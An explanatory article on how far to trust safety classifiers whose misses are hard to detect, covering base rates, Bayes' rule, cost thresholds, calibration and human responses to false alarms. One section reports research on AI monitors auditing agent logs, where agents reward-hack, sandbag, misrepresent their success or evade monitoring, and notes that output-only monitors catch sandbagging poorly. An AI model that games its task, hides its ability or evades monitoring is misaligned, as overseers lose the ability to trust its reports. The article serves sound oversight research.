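# Trust in automated safety classifiers whose misses are hard to detect

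## What is a safety classifier, and why are its misses harder to see than its false alarms?

A safety classifier is an automated system that sorts cases into those that may be harmful and those it treats as safe. A case can be a photograph, a chat message, a medical scan, a few seconds of video or a command that a program is about to run. Organisations use these systems when they have too many cases for people to check. People usually review the cases the system flags and let the rest through without review.

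Safety classifiers are used in many settings. In breast screening, software scores each mammogram for the risk of cancer so that radiologists can look more closely at those with high scores. In schools and public buildings, software scans security footage for anything that looks like a gun and alerts a guard or a monitoring centre. Online platforms run classifiers over images and messages to find child sexual abuse material, grooming (an adult gaining a child's trust in order to abuse the child) or signs that a user may be suicidal. When a company lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) run code or send email, a second system can screen each action and hold back those it flags as dangerous.

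### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers give each case a score that rises with the estimated likelihood or severity of harm. If the score is above a threshold set by the operator, the classifier flags the case as possibly harmful. Otherwise the case passes without a flag. Someone downstream cannot tell whether a case that passed scored just under the threshold or near zero.

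OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes failures of this kind in ChatGPT. Some content that the system should have blocked got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated its severity, and OpenAI responded by tuning its thresholds. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse on messaging services, notes that reducing one kind of error typically increases the other, and that each provider can choose the balance that suits its service.

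A case is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a messaging service runs a classifier over 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier flags 80% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flag | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 800 correct flags | 200 misses | 1,000 |
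| Harmless messages | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 correct passes | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

A false alarm (or false positive) is a flag on a harmless case. A miss (or false negative) is a harmful case that the classifier passes. Four measures follow from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful: 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags: 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
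- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags: 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 800 of 10,790, or about 7.4%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that are flagged, but people often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong. In the example the false-alarm rate is 1%, yet nearly 93% of the flags are false, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. Official documents use both quantities. *Annexes 11-14* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, define the false positive rate as a share of the negative (harmless) cases. The "error ratio" that the European Commission publishes for Google is a share of the flags. In 2024, human reviewers did not confirm 10 of 1,834 flagged items, or 0.54%. Anyone comparing two published error rates therefore has to check their denominators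 first.

Overall accuracy is even less useful. The classifier in the example labels 98.98% of the messages correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would do better, at 99.9%.

Real base rates can be even lower than the example's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, half the rate in the table. OpenAI adds that useful recall at such rates means tolerating some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

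### Who learns about each error

A reviewer who checks a flagged item usually learns whether the flag was right. If the service's reviewers checked all 10,790 flags and judged each one correctly, they would know the classifier's precision exactly but nothing about its recall, because nobody reviews the items it passes. With 800 correct flags, recall would be 80% if the classifier had missed 200 harmful items and about 29% if it had missed 2,000, but the reviewers would see the same flags in both cases.

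False alarms also give someone a reason to object. A user whose account a platform has wrongly suspended can appeal, and some platforms count their errors from those appeals. Meta's error ratio in the European Commission's report is calculated this way. In 2024 Meta acted on 1.5 million items, users appealed against its action on about 76,900 of them, and Meta restored about 1,800. The true number of false alarms may be higher, since not everyone appeals. The sender of an abusive image that a classifier missed has no reason to report the error. The regulation behind the report requires the number and ratio of false positives, and the Commission's provider-by-provider table of errors covers only those. Google mentions that it monitors recall, but the table doesn't include the result.

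People discover a miss only through later harm, a complaint, or an audit of passes, in which they check a sample of passed cases to find and count misses. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) lists similar ways for services that look for sexual images shared without consent to find misses: user reports, complaints, community moderation and sampling. Most of the guidance concerns how much detected content people should review, but one paragraph adds that proper quality assurance is likely to require human review of undetected content too.

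These routes differ in what they can catch. A complaint depends on somebody noticing the harm and knowing where to report it. In some settings harm reliably reveals a miss, but by then the damage is done. Lee and See, two engineers whose work on trust is discussed below, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Of these routes, only an audit involves searching for misses before they cause harm.

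Outsiders often know no more than the reviewers. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, argue that companies deploy child-safety classifiers with little standard documentation of how they work or where they fail. Engineers choosing between products typically cannot find out how often each one misses AI-generated abuse images. They also usually cannot tell whether a vendor trained its classifier on confirmed abuse material or combined a nudity detector with an age estimator, a method that can miss images in which the child's face is out of view. The article is an opinion piece that campaigns for more disclosure, but its explanation is plausible: fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for new abuse material, and the law forbids most people to possess the images that a test would need.

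### Rarity, delay and disagreement

Misses are rare among passes, so they are harder to find than false alarms even when someone looks for them. In the example, about one pass in 4,946 is a miss. A reviewer who opens 100 random flags will see around 93 false alarms, but one who opens 100 random passes has about a 2% chance of finding even one miss and will probably conclude that there are none. OpenAI similarly says of its own estimates that when events are this uncommon, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

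Many harms also take a long time to show. In breast screening, cancers that appear after a clear result are called *interval cancers*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), a Swedish trial, defines them as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed between two rounds or within two years of the last scheduled one. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, traced 18 such cancers. The median time from the clear screen to the diagnosis was 239 days, and the shortest was 98. Eight of the cancers were found because they could be felt in the breast, nine through extra MRI scans for high-risk patients, and one by chance on a chest scan. The AI tool had given 8 of the 18 examinations a low risk score,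 which would have looked like a correct pass on the day of screening.

A classifier's measured recall can also be too high because some misses are discovered late. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compared AI scores with later diagnoses in the Norwegian screening programme. The 10% of examinations with the highest scores contained 93% of the cancers found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. An evaluator who counted only the cancers found at screening would therefore have reported a much higher recall than one who waited. Software errors don't explain the whole gap, though, since some interval cancers leave no visible trace on the earlier image.

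Deciding how many interval cancers left no trace on the earlier images takes judgement. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 women who later had an interval cancer. They classed 8 as false negatives and 19 as true negatives, meaning that the earlier reading was right to find nothing. The other 19 showed minimal signs, some significant and some non-specific. Even in hindsight, the number of misses is 8 if only the false negatives count, and 27 if the cases with minimal signs count too.

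Online content has the same problem, and often no later diagnosis settles the matter. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate chatbot responses in mental-health conversations as desirable or undesirable, their agreement ranged from 71% to 77%. The clinicians rated the chatbot's replies, not the users' messages, but a classifier for either would have to learn from labels that experts dispute. What counts as a miss also depends on the definition. Hash matching, for example, compares an image's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known images. Under Ofcom's guidance, an undetected image is a false negative only if the technology, as currently configured, was meant to detect it. An abusive image that nobody has yet put on the list is therefore not a miss, however much harm it does.

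### Trust, compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish between people's view of how good a classifier is and whether they act on its output. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help achieve the person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

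The behaviour has two forms, which Meyer distinguishes in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance means acting on a flag as if it were correct, and reliance means treating a pass as if it were correct and not looking further. Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for any use of automation, but the narrow sense is more useful for classifiers because it separates how people respond to a flag from how they respond to a pass.

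Trust does not determine either behaviour. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which people reported high trust in a system but chose to do the task by hand, and others in which people reported low trust but used a poor system anyway, particularly under a heavy workload. The same can happen with a classifier. A moderator who distrusts it will still let 989,210 messages through unread, because no team could read that many. A guard who expects the next gun alert to be a false alarm caused by an umbrella may have orders to respond anyway. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer trust from what people do, or predict what people will do from a questionnaire about trust.

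Lee and See call trust in automation well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, which for a classifier means how often it is right in the case at hand. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads people to give up a system that would have helped them. Lee and See say trust should also have good *resolution*, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust, and that it should be specific. Functional specificity means trusting each function of a system according to how well that function works. Temporal specificity means that trust changes when conditions do. If a weapon detector works worse after dark, the guard on the night shift should trust it less than the guard on the day shift.

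Functional specificity is the part that matters most here, because flagging and passing are two functions and their records can be very different. In the running example a flag is correct about 7.4% of the time and a pass about 99.98% of the time. A reviewer who held one level of trust for the whole system, say the 98.98% that matches its overall accuracy, would believe far too many flags. A reviewer who had grown tired of false alarms and wrote the system off would doubt nearly a million passes that are almost all correct. The right attitude to this classifier is to believe it when it passes a message and doubt it when it flags one. (The belief owes more to the rarity of harm than to the classifier, since 99.9% of the messages were harmless to begin with, and it offers no comfort about the 200 misses.)

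The advice can be the opposite for another system. Reviewers confirmed more than 99% of the items that Google's hash matching flagged in 2024, so its flags deserve considerable trust. A pass means only that the image did not match the list of known abuse images, so a newly made one would pass every time.

Reviewers can calibrate their trust in a classifier's flags fairly easily, because every flag they review adds to the evidence. Unless somebody also audits the items the classifier passes, reviewers have little basis for deciding how far to trust a pass except the errors they find among the flags, which are all false alarms.

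## How much should one flag, or one pass, change a reviewer's mind?

A flag should raise a reviewer's estimate of the probability of harm, and a pass should lower it. The size of the change depends on how often the classifier gives that output for harmful cases relative to harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines this ratio with the reviewer's initial estimate to give the new one.

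### Bayes' rule for flags and passes

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a case is harmful with the chance that it is harmless. A base rate of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The formula is:

odds after the output = odds before the output × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an output is the chance of getting it if the case is harmful, divided by the chance of getting it if the case is harmless. For a flag, this is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. For a pass, it is the miss rate divided by the share of harmless cases that pass.

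The classifier in the messaging example flags 80% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 80. Before screening, the chance that a message is harmful is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying those odds by 80 gives 80 to 999, a probability of 80 in 1,079, or 7.4%. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 20% divided by 99%, or about 0.2, so a pass lowers the chance of harm to about 1 in 4,950.

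Now suppose the service runs the same classifier over messages from accounts that other users have reported, and 1 in 10 of those messages is harmful. The likelihood ratios stay the same, but the starting odds are 1 to 9.

| | All messages | Messages from reported accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm before the output | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of harm after a flag | 7.4% | 90% |
| Chance of harm after a pass | 0.02% (1 in 4,950) | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

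A moderator who moves from the general queue to the reported accounts should trust flags much more and passes much less, even though the classifier is the same. A message from the reported accounts that passes is still 22 times as likely to be harmful as an unscreened ordinary message.

The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both groups, but they may differ. People who expect moderators to watch them may use coded language, which would lower recall. Heated but harmless arguments may be more common among reported accounts, which would raise the false-alarm rate. An operator applying the rule to a particular group needs error rates measured on that group.

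The two likelihood ratios also depend on different errors. If engineers halved the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, a flag's ratio would double to 160, while a pass's ratio would barely change. If they halved the miss rate to 10%, a pass's ratio would fall by half, to about 0.1, and a flag's ratio would rise only from 80 to 90. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on the miss rate, which operators often don't know. If the classifier had missed 2,000 harmful messages rather than 200, a flag would still be right 7.4% of the time, but 1 in 495 passed messages would be harmful rather than 1 in 4,950.

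### From a probability to a decision

Whether a 7.4% chance of harm justifies a flag depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_fa the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fa, because the flag is an error only if the case is harmless. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

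p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag a case when harm is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to a 1% chance of harm.

With a threshold of 1%, the flags in the general queue are worth acting on even though nearly 93% of them are false. A passed message there is far less than 1% likely to be harmful, so moderators can leave it unread. Among the reported accounts, however, a passed message still has a 2.2% chance of being harmful, so moderators should read the passed messages too. The classifier can then only help them decide which messages to read first. If the operator can see the classifier's scores, it could lower the score threshold for those accounts until the remaining passes are safe enough to leave unread.

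The threshold applies to the least suspicious case that the classifier flags. Precision is an average over all flags, including the obvious ones, so it is usually much higher than the threshold. If most flagged cases are clear-cut, an operator can set the threshold at 1% and still find that most flags are correct.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after the flag. If the flag only sends an item to a reviewer, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of work. But Business Standard reports that when ChatGPT's safeguards flag a user's attempt to get sexual material about children, the service removes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours. Suppose that, compared with a wasted review, a wrongful suspension is 20 times as bad and a miss is 99 times as bad. The threshold for sending a case to a reviewer would be a 1% probability of a violation, and the threshold for suspending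 the user would be about 17%, so a service that uses one score for both decisions needs two thresholds.

### When a score is not a probability

The cost formula works only if p is the real probability of harm. Engineers call a classifier's scores calibrated if they match how often harm occurs, so that about 70% of the cases that score 0.7 are harmful. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, refers to what people believe about the classifier.) Many scores are not calibrated, and some only rank cases. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists a Google tool that gives each image a review priority. A higher priority means abuse is more likely, but it doesn't give the probability.

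A score can also look like a probability without being one. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, in which an AI agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task as intended. Following its prompt, a language model reads a record of an agent's work and gives a number from 0 to 100, meant as the probability that the user would want the record flagged as a possible reward hack. Nothing in the prompt ensures that 70% of the records rated 70 are reward hacks. The score is also meant to reflect what a user would want to see, and a cautious user might want to see many records that turn out to be harmless.

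Suppose the operator flags everything that scores above 1%, but the scores are ten times too high. Some flagged cases will have only a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and flagging one of those has about ten times the expected loss of passing it. Reviewers will probably notice, because false alarms will fill their queue. If the scores are ten times too low, a case with a 9% chance of being harmful will score 0.9% and pass, with about ten times the expected loss of flagging it. No reviewer will see that case, so this error can last much longer.

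One common cause of bad calibration is a change in the base rate. Developers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, because a realistic sample would contain too few harmful ones to learn from. The starting odds in such a set are even, so a calibrated score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, implies a likelihood ratio of 9. Among ordinary messages, where the starting odds are 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who took the score literally would think the message 90% likely to be harmful, when its actual probability is below the 1% threshold for review. Correcting for the base rate is simple arithmetic, but it works only if the training examples resemble the messages on the service.

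An operator can test calibration by grouping past cases by score and counting how many in each group were harmful. For the low scores, this means reviewing cases that passed. Without this test, the operator can still use the scores to decide which cases to review first, but not to estimate how much harm remains among the rest.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, according to The Indian Express (2026). The company developed it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main American reporting system for such material. Unlike hash matching, the classifier can flag new images, because it examines what an image shows. It gives a separate signal that AI may have generated the image. OpenAI offers it free to organisations it has vetted.

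The press accounts describe the score as a way to decide which images reviewers should look at first, not as the probability that an image is abusive. To use the score in the cost formula, an organisation would first have to find out how often its own images with a given score are abusive. OpenAI insists that people review the results, as UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports, and won't give the tool to individual developers without training in such reviews.

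When human reviewers checked flags on images from a live service, they confirmed 72% as new abuse material, according to El Observador. That is far higher than the 7.4% in the messaging example, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. A precision of 72% means odds of about 2.6 to 1 that a flagged image is abusive. Reaching those odds would take a likelihood ratio of about 23 if 1 in 10 of the service's images was abusive, and about 2,570 if 1 in 1,000 was. Without the base rate, nobody can tell how well the classifier would do on another service.

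In OpenAI's early evaluations, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and its flags were about twice as likely to be correct. The doubling follows from the other two results and is not separate evidence, because finding the same number of abusive images with 48% fewer flags means having about 1.9 times the precision. If the new classifier's 72% precision was measured on the same images, the existing system would have needed about 192 flags to find what the new one found with 100, and about 37% of its flags would have been correct.

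UA.News instead reports 48% fewer *false* flags. If that were right and the new classifier's precision were 72%, the existing system's precision would have been about 57%, and the new flags would be only 1.3 times as likely to be correct. The reported doubling therefore fits a fall in all flags much better.

Under either description, reviewers would save a lot of work and see fewer images for each abusive one they find. But the 72% is a precision figure, so it doesn't directly measure misses. Matching the existing system's total doesn't show how many images the new system misses unless someone knows how many the existing one missed. The two systems may also have found different images, in which case an organisation that switched would start to miss some it used to catch.

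A test for misses needs harmful cases that the testers already know about. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a reward-hacking detector for both false alarms and misses. The researchers checked by hand all 63 flags it had raised on two AI models, and every flag was right. To test for misses, they inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing the agent had done could account for that answer. It also flagged 2 of the 45 comparison runs, where code the agent had run did produce the answer.

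These results suggest a recall of about 95% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%, so the likelihood ratio is about 21 for a flag and about 0.06 for a pass. The figures come from fewer than 50 runs in each group. They also cover only one kind of cheating, and an agent whose cheating was better hidden than the planted answers might get past the detector more often.

### AI models that audit agent logs

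AI agents produce more records than people can read, so companies and researchers have begun using other AI models to search them for misbehaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this when it investigated how a swarm of agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. METR warned that the models may have made errors it had not caught. One model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

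Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked five AI models to find misbehaviour in agent logs that METR's reviewers had already labelled by hand. The models looked for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

The results are broadly in line with METR's own (2025), in which the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour at the same false-alarm rate. METR also reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad log scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms in real use.

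A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, puts the recall for reward hacking at about 98% and adds that the auditors raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The two figures are compatible. With a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 19.6, and the number of false alarms depends on the base rate:

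| Share of logs with reward hacking | Share of flags that are correct | False alarms per 100 catches | Chance of reward hacking after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5 | 1 in 49 |
| 10% | 69% | 46 | 1 in 430 |
| 2% | 29% | 250 | 1 in 2,330 |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 5,100 | 1 in 47,500 |

With 3,000 false flags for every 2,000 correct ones, 40% of flags are correct. If those figures come from a 98% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate, about 3.3% of the logs are bad. If half the logs in a test set were bad, few of the same auditor's flags would be false. METR's set includes behaviour that researchers deliberately prompted as well as behaviour that arose naturally, so its share of bad logs can't be used to estimate the share in ordinary use.

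*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, is a better guide. It found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Neither behavior is quite the same as reward hacking, but 2% is a reasonable figure to try. At that rate, an auditor with the error rates above would flag about 590 of the 8,600 sessions, about 169 correctly and about 421 as false alarms, and would miss three or four bad sessions.

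For a few thousand sessions, people could check that many flags. A company with a million sessions would have to check nearly 69,000.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested can be extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it. Estimating the base rate doesn't require knowing which flags are false alarms, because their expected number can be subtracted from the total. If the auditor flags 6.9% of all logs and its false-alarm rate is 5%, the base rate is the remaining 1.9 percentage points divided by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate (93 percentage points), or about 2%. When misbehaviour is this rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate substantially. If the real rate were 4%, the same 6.9% would imply a base rate of about 3%.

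A pass from these auditors is also stronger evidence against some kinds of misbehaviour than others. It cuts the odds of reward hacking, where recall is 98%, by a factor of nearly 50, but cuts the odds of sandbagging, where recall is 80%, by a factor of less than 5. The reduction for sandbagging may be even smaller in practice, because the test examples typically came from a model that was told to sabotage its task, with the instruction then edited out of its recorded reasoning. An agent that sandbagged without such an instruction might leave fewer traces. METR also found that monitors need to see an agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, whereas reward hacking tends to show in the agent's output. A pass from an auditor that sees only the output is therefore even weaker evidence that the agent did its best.

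## How do false alarms and misses change what people do?

People who work with a classifier adjust how they act when they notice its errors, and seldom calculate what a flag or a pass is worth. Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting on a flag) from reliance (not looking further into a passed case). Compliance should depend on how often flags are right and reliance on how often passes are right, so false alarms should lower only compliance and misses only reliance. Experiments support this prediction for misses, but false alarms often lower reliance as well as compliance.

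### Testing the prediction

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which changed every 30 seconds. This failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided, and each of the other three had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure.

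| Aid | Failures flagged | Normal trials flagged | Flags that were right | Passes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 100% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 56% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 56% |

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen showed whether the student's answer had been right.

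Misses had the effect Meyer predicted. When the miss-prone aid gave an alert, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). But they didn't trust the aid when it was silent. They checked the gauge themselves and caught all but 5% of its misses, and their tracking got worse.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They accepted 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones. Meyer's account predicted this lower compliance, but these students also tracked the target badly before any alert had sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded, but their tracking error averaged 243 on the experiment's scale, against roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. The miss-prone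 group averaged 182, and the difference between it and the false-alarm group could be due to chance. On the gauge task, the false-alarm group did clearly worse than both the miss-prone group and students with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. People notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until the trial ends, if at all, so repeated false alarms may convince them that the whole system is error-prone. The alerts may also have been distracting, or students may have watched the gauge early to be ready for the next alert. The researchers doubt this last explanation because the students responded slowly. But the aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials and was wrong in nearly half of those, so even someone who completely trusted its silence would have had reason to look early. The experiment had only eight students in each group, and the aid flagged 80% of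 normal trials, so it is better evidence that false alarms can lower reliance than of how much they usually do.

An earlier drone simulation, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), tracked pilots' eye movements. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks, but the experiment had too little statistical power to be conclusive.

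In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) used aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. Before each grid they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". For half the students, 90% of red cues were right, and either 75% or 95% of green cues were. For the other half, 90% of green cues were right, and either 75% or 95% of red cues were.

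The researchers measured compliance as how much more readily students reported a threat after a red cue than with no cue, and reliance as how much less readily they reported one after a green cue than with no cue. Compliance did not depend on how often green cues were right, but reliance did depend on how often red cues were right. When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, students ignored the green cues, even though 90% of the green cues were right. Drnec and colleagues' review similarly reports that the share of flags that were correct strongly affected reliance only when that share was below 75%.

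In this experiment misses were as visible as false alarms, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so the result can't be explained simply by false alarms being easier to notice. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them check for themselves.

### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond to the next alarm more slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this loss of compliance the cry-wolf effect, a phrase they trace to Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) note in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events, so most of the alarms are false.

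Ignoring an alarm that is usually false can be the right decision. Under the rule in the previous section, that depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose 5% of a weapon detector's alerts are real. If ignoring a real alert were 10 times as bad as responding to a false one, a guard should respond only when the probability that an alert is real is above 9%, so the guard should ignore these alerts. If it were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%, and the guard should respond to all of them. The second ratio is much more plausible than the first for weapons, though it might not be for a printer's warning light.

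So a low response rate or a slow response doesn't show that people have made a mistake. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid took longer because they checked, and they still caught most real failures. Their overall performance is harder to defend, because they did worse than the unaided students, whom they could have matched by ignoring the aid. They also had no reason to doubt the aid when it raised no alarm, since they knew that its only errors were false alarms.

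People sometimes respond to warnings they should ignore. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), students sorted items in a simulated production task with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid its warnings were, but they kept responding to non-valid warnings throughout the experiment.

### Drivers who ignored good warnings

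*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) tested how drivers respond to imperfect warnings. In the first experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard, and the drivers pressed a key to show whether it was on the left or the right. In one block of clips, the warning system beeped for 80% of the hazards and missed the rest. Drivers responded faster with a warning than without one, even when it came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. A warning half a second before the hazard made responses about 400 milliseconds faster but lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

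The second experiment added false alarms. Another 48 drivers watched clips, only half of which contained a hazard. The system was right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, both when it beeped and when it stayed silent. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than it did without warnings. The 50% group was right to ignore the beeps, which carried no information, but the 80% group ignored them too, even though a beep raised the probability of a hazard from 50% to 80%.

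This result differs from earlier findings that people respond more to more reliable warnings, and from some driving simulations that found faster braking even when over 20% of warnings were false. Drnec and colleagues' review concludes that most people keep using and benefiting from automation if its errors are predictable and its error rate is no higher than about 30%. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may react to the number of false alarms as well as the rate. Their drivers heard at least 20 false alarms in a session, compared with eight or fewer in several earlier studies. Song and Wolfe didn't test this explanation by changing the number while holding the rate constant.

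Other factors could explain the result. Drivers located about 93% of hazards correctly, which left little room for improvement in accuracy. The two experiments also differed in more than false alarms. The chance of a hazard fell from 100% to 50%, and drivers now had to decide whether there was a hazard before saying where it was. The drivers also didn't ignore the beeps completely, since they responded faster to a harmless clip if it contained a false warning. The experiment shows that a fairly accurate warning can fail to help attentive people, but it doesn't show that false alarms alone caused the failure.

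### Answering only a share of the alarms

Some people respond to a share of alarms equal to the share that are true, which is called *probability matching*. If 30% of alarms are true, they respond to about 30% of all alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton used the term in 1995 for responses to alarms of varying reliability.

When the alarms all look alike, matching leads to greater losses than the best fixed policy, even though it feels like a compromise. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 identical flags, of which 30 are correct, and picks 30 at random to act on. On average, the reviewer will act on 9 correct flags and 21 false ones, and ignore the other 21 correct flags. The table gives the total loss if acting on a false flag counts as a loss of 1.

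| Policy | Ignoring a correct flag costs 1 | Ignoring a correct flag costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on all 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Act on 30 at random | 42 | 231 |
| Ignore all 100 | 30 | 300 |

Each flag has the same 30% chance of being correct, so the best response to one is the best response to all. If acting on a false flag is as bad as ignoring a correct one, the reviewer should ignore every flag. If ignoring a correct flag is 10 times as bad, the reviewer should act on every flag. Matching, which means acting on a random 30% of flags, would then cause more than three times as much expected harm. Acting on only some flags causes an amount of expected harm between that of ignoring them all and that of acting on them all, unless those two policies tie.

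The calculation changes if the reviewer can examine the cases. Someone who opens all 100 items and acts on the 30 that look worst may be doing an excellent job, even though matching would produce the same response rate. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with about two-thirds of its alerts, not far from the 56% that were true. But they accepted 93% of the true alerts and only 35% of the false ones, so they weren't choosing at random. To detect matching, a researcher therefore has to know which alarms people answered as well as how many.

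### How well people use an aid

Wiczorek and Meyer compared how people used an aid with how they could best have used it. They asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty. Half of the products were faulty. A correct decision earned ten points and either kind of error lost ten, and the points counted as tickets in a cash lottery.

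Each student worked first alone and then with an aid, which showed a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass" under the picture. For half of the students, 90% of the aid's red cues and 90% of its green cues were right. For the other half, 70% of each were right. The researchers had adjusted the pictures so that an unaided student's accuracy would fall between that of the two aids. Everyone practised with feedback, including 80 trials with the aid. During the 200 test trials, half of the students with each aid still got feedback after every decision and half did not, which made four groups of 20.

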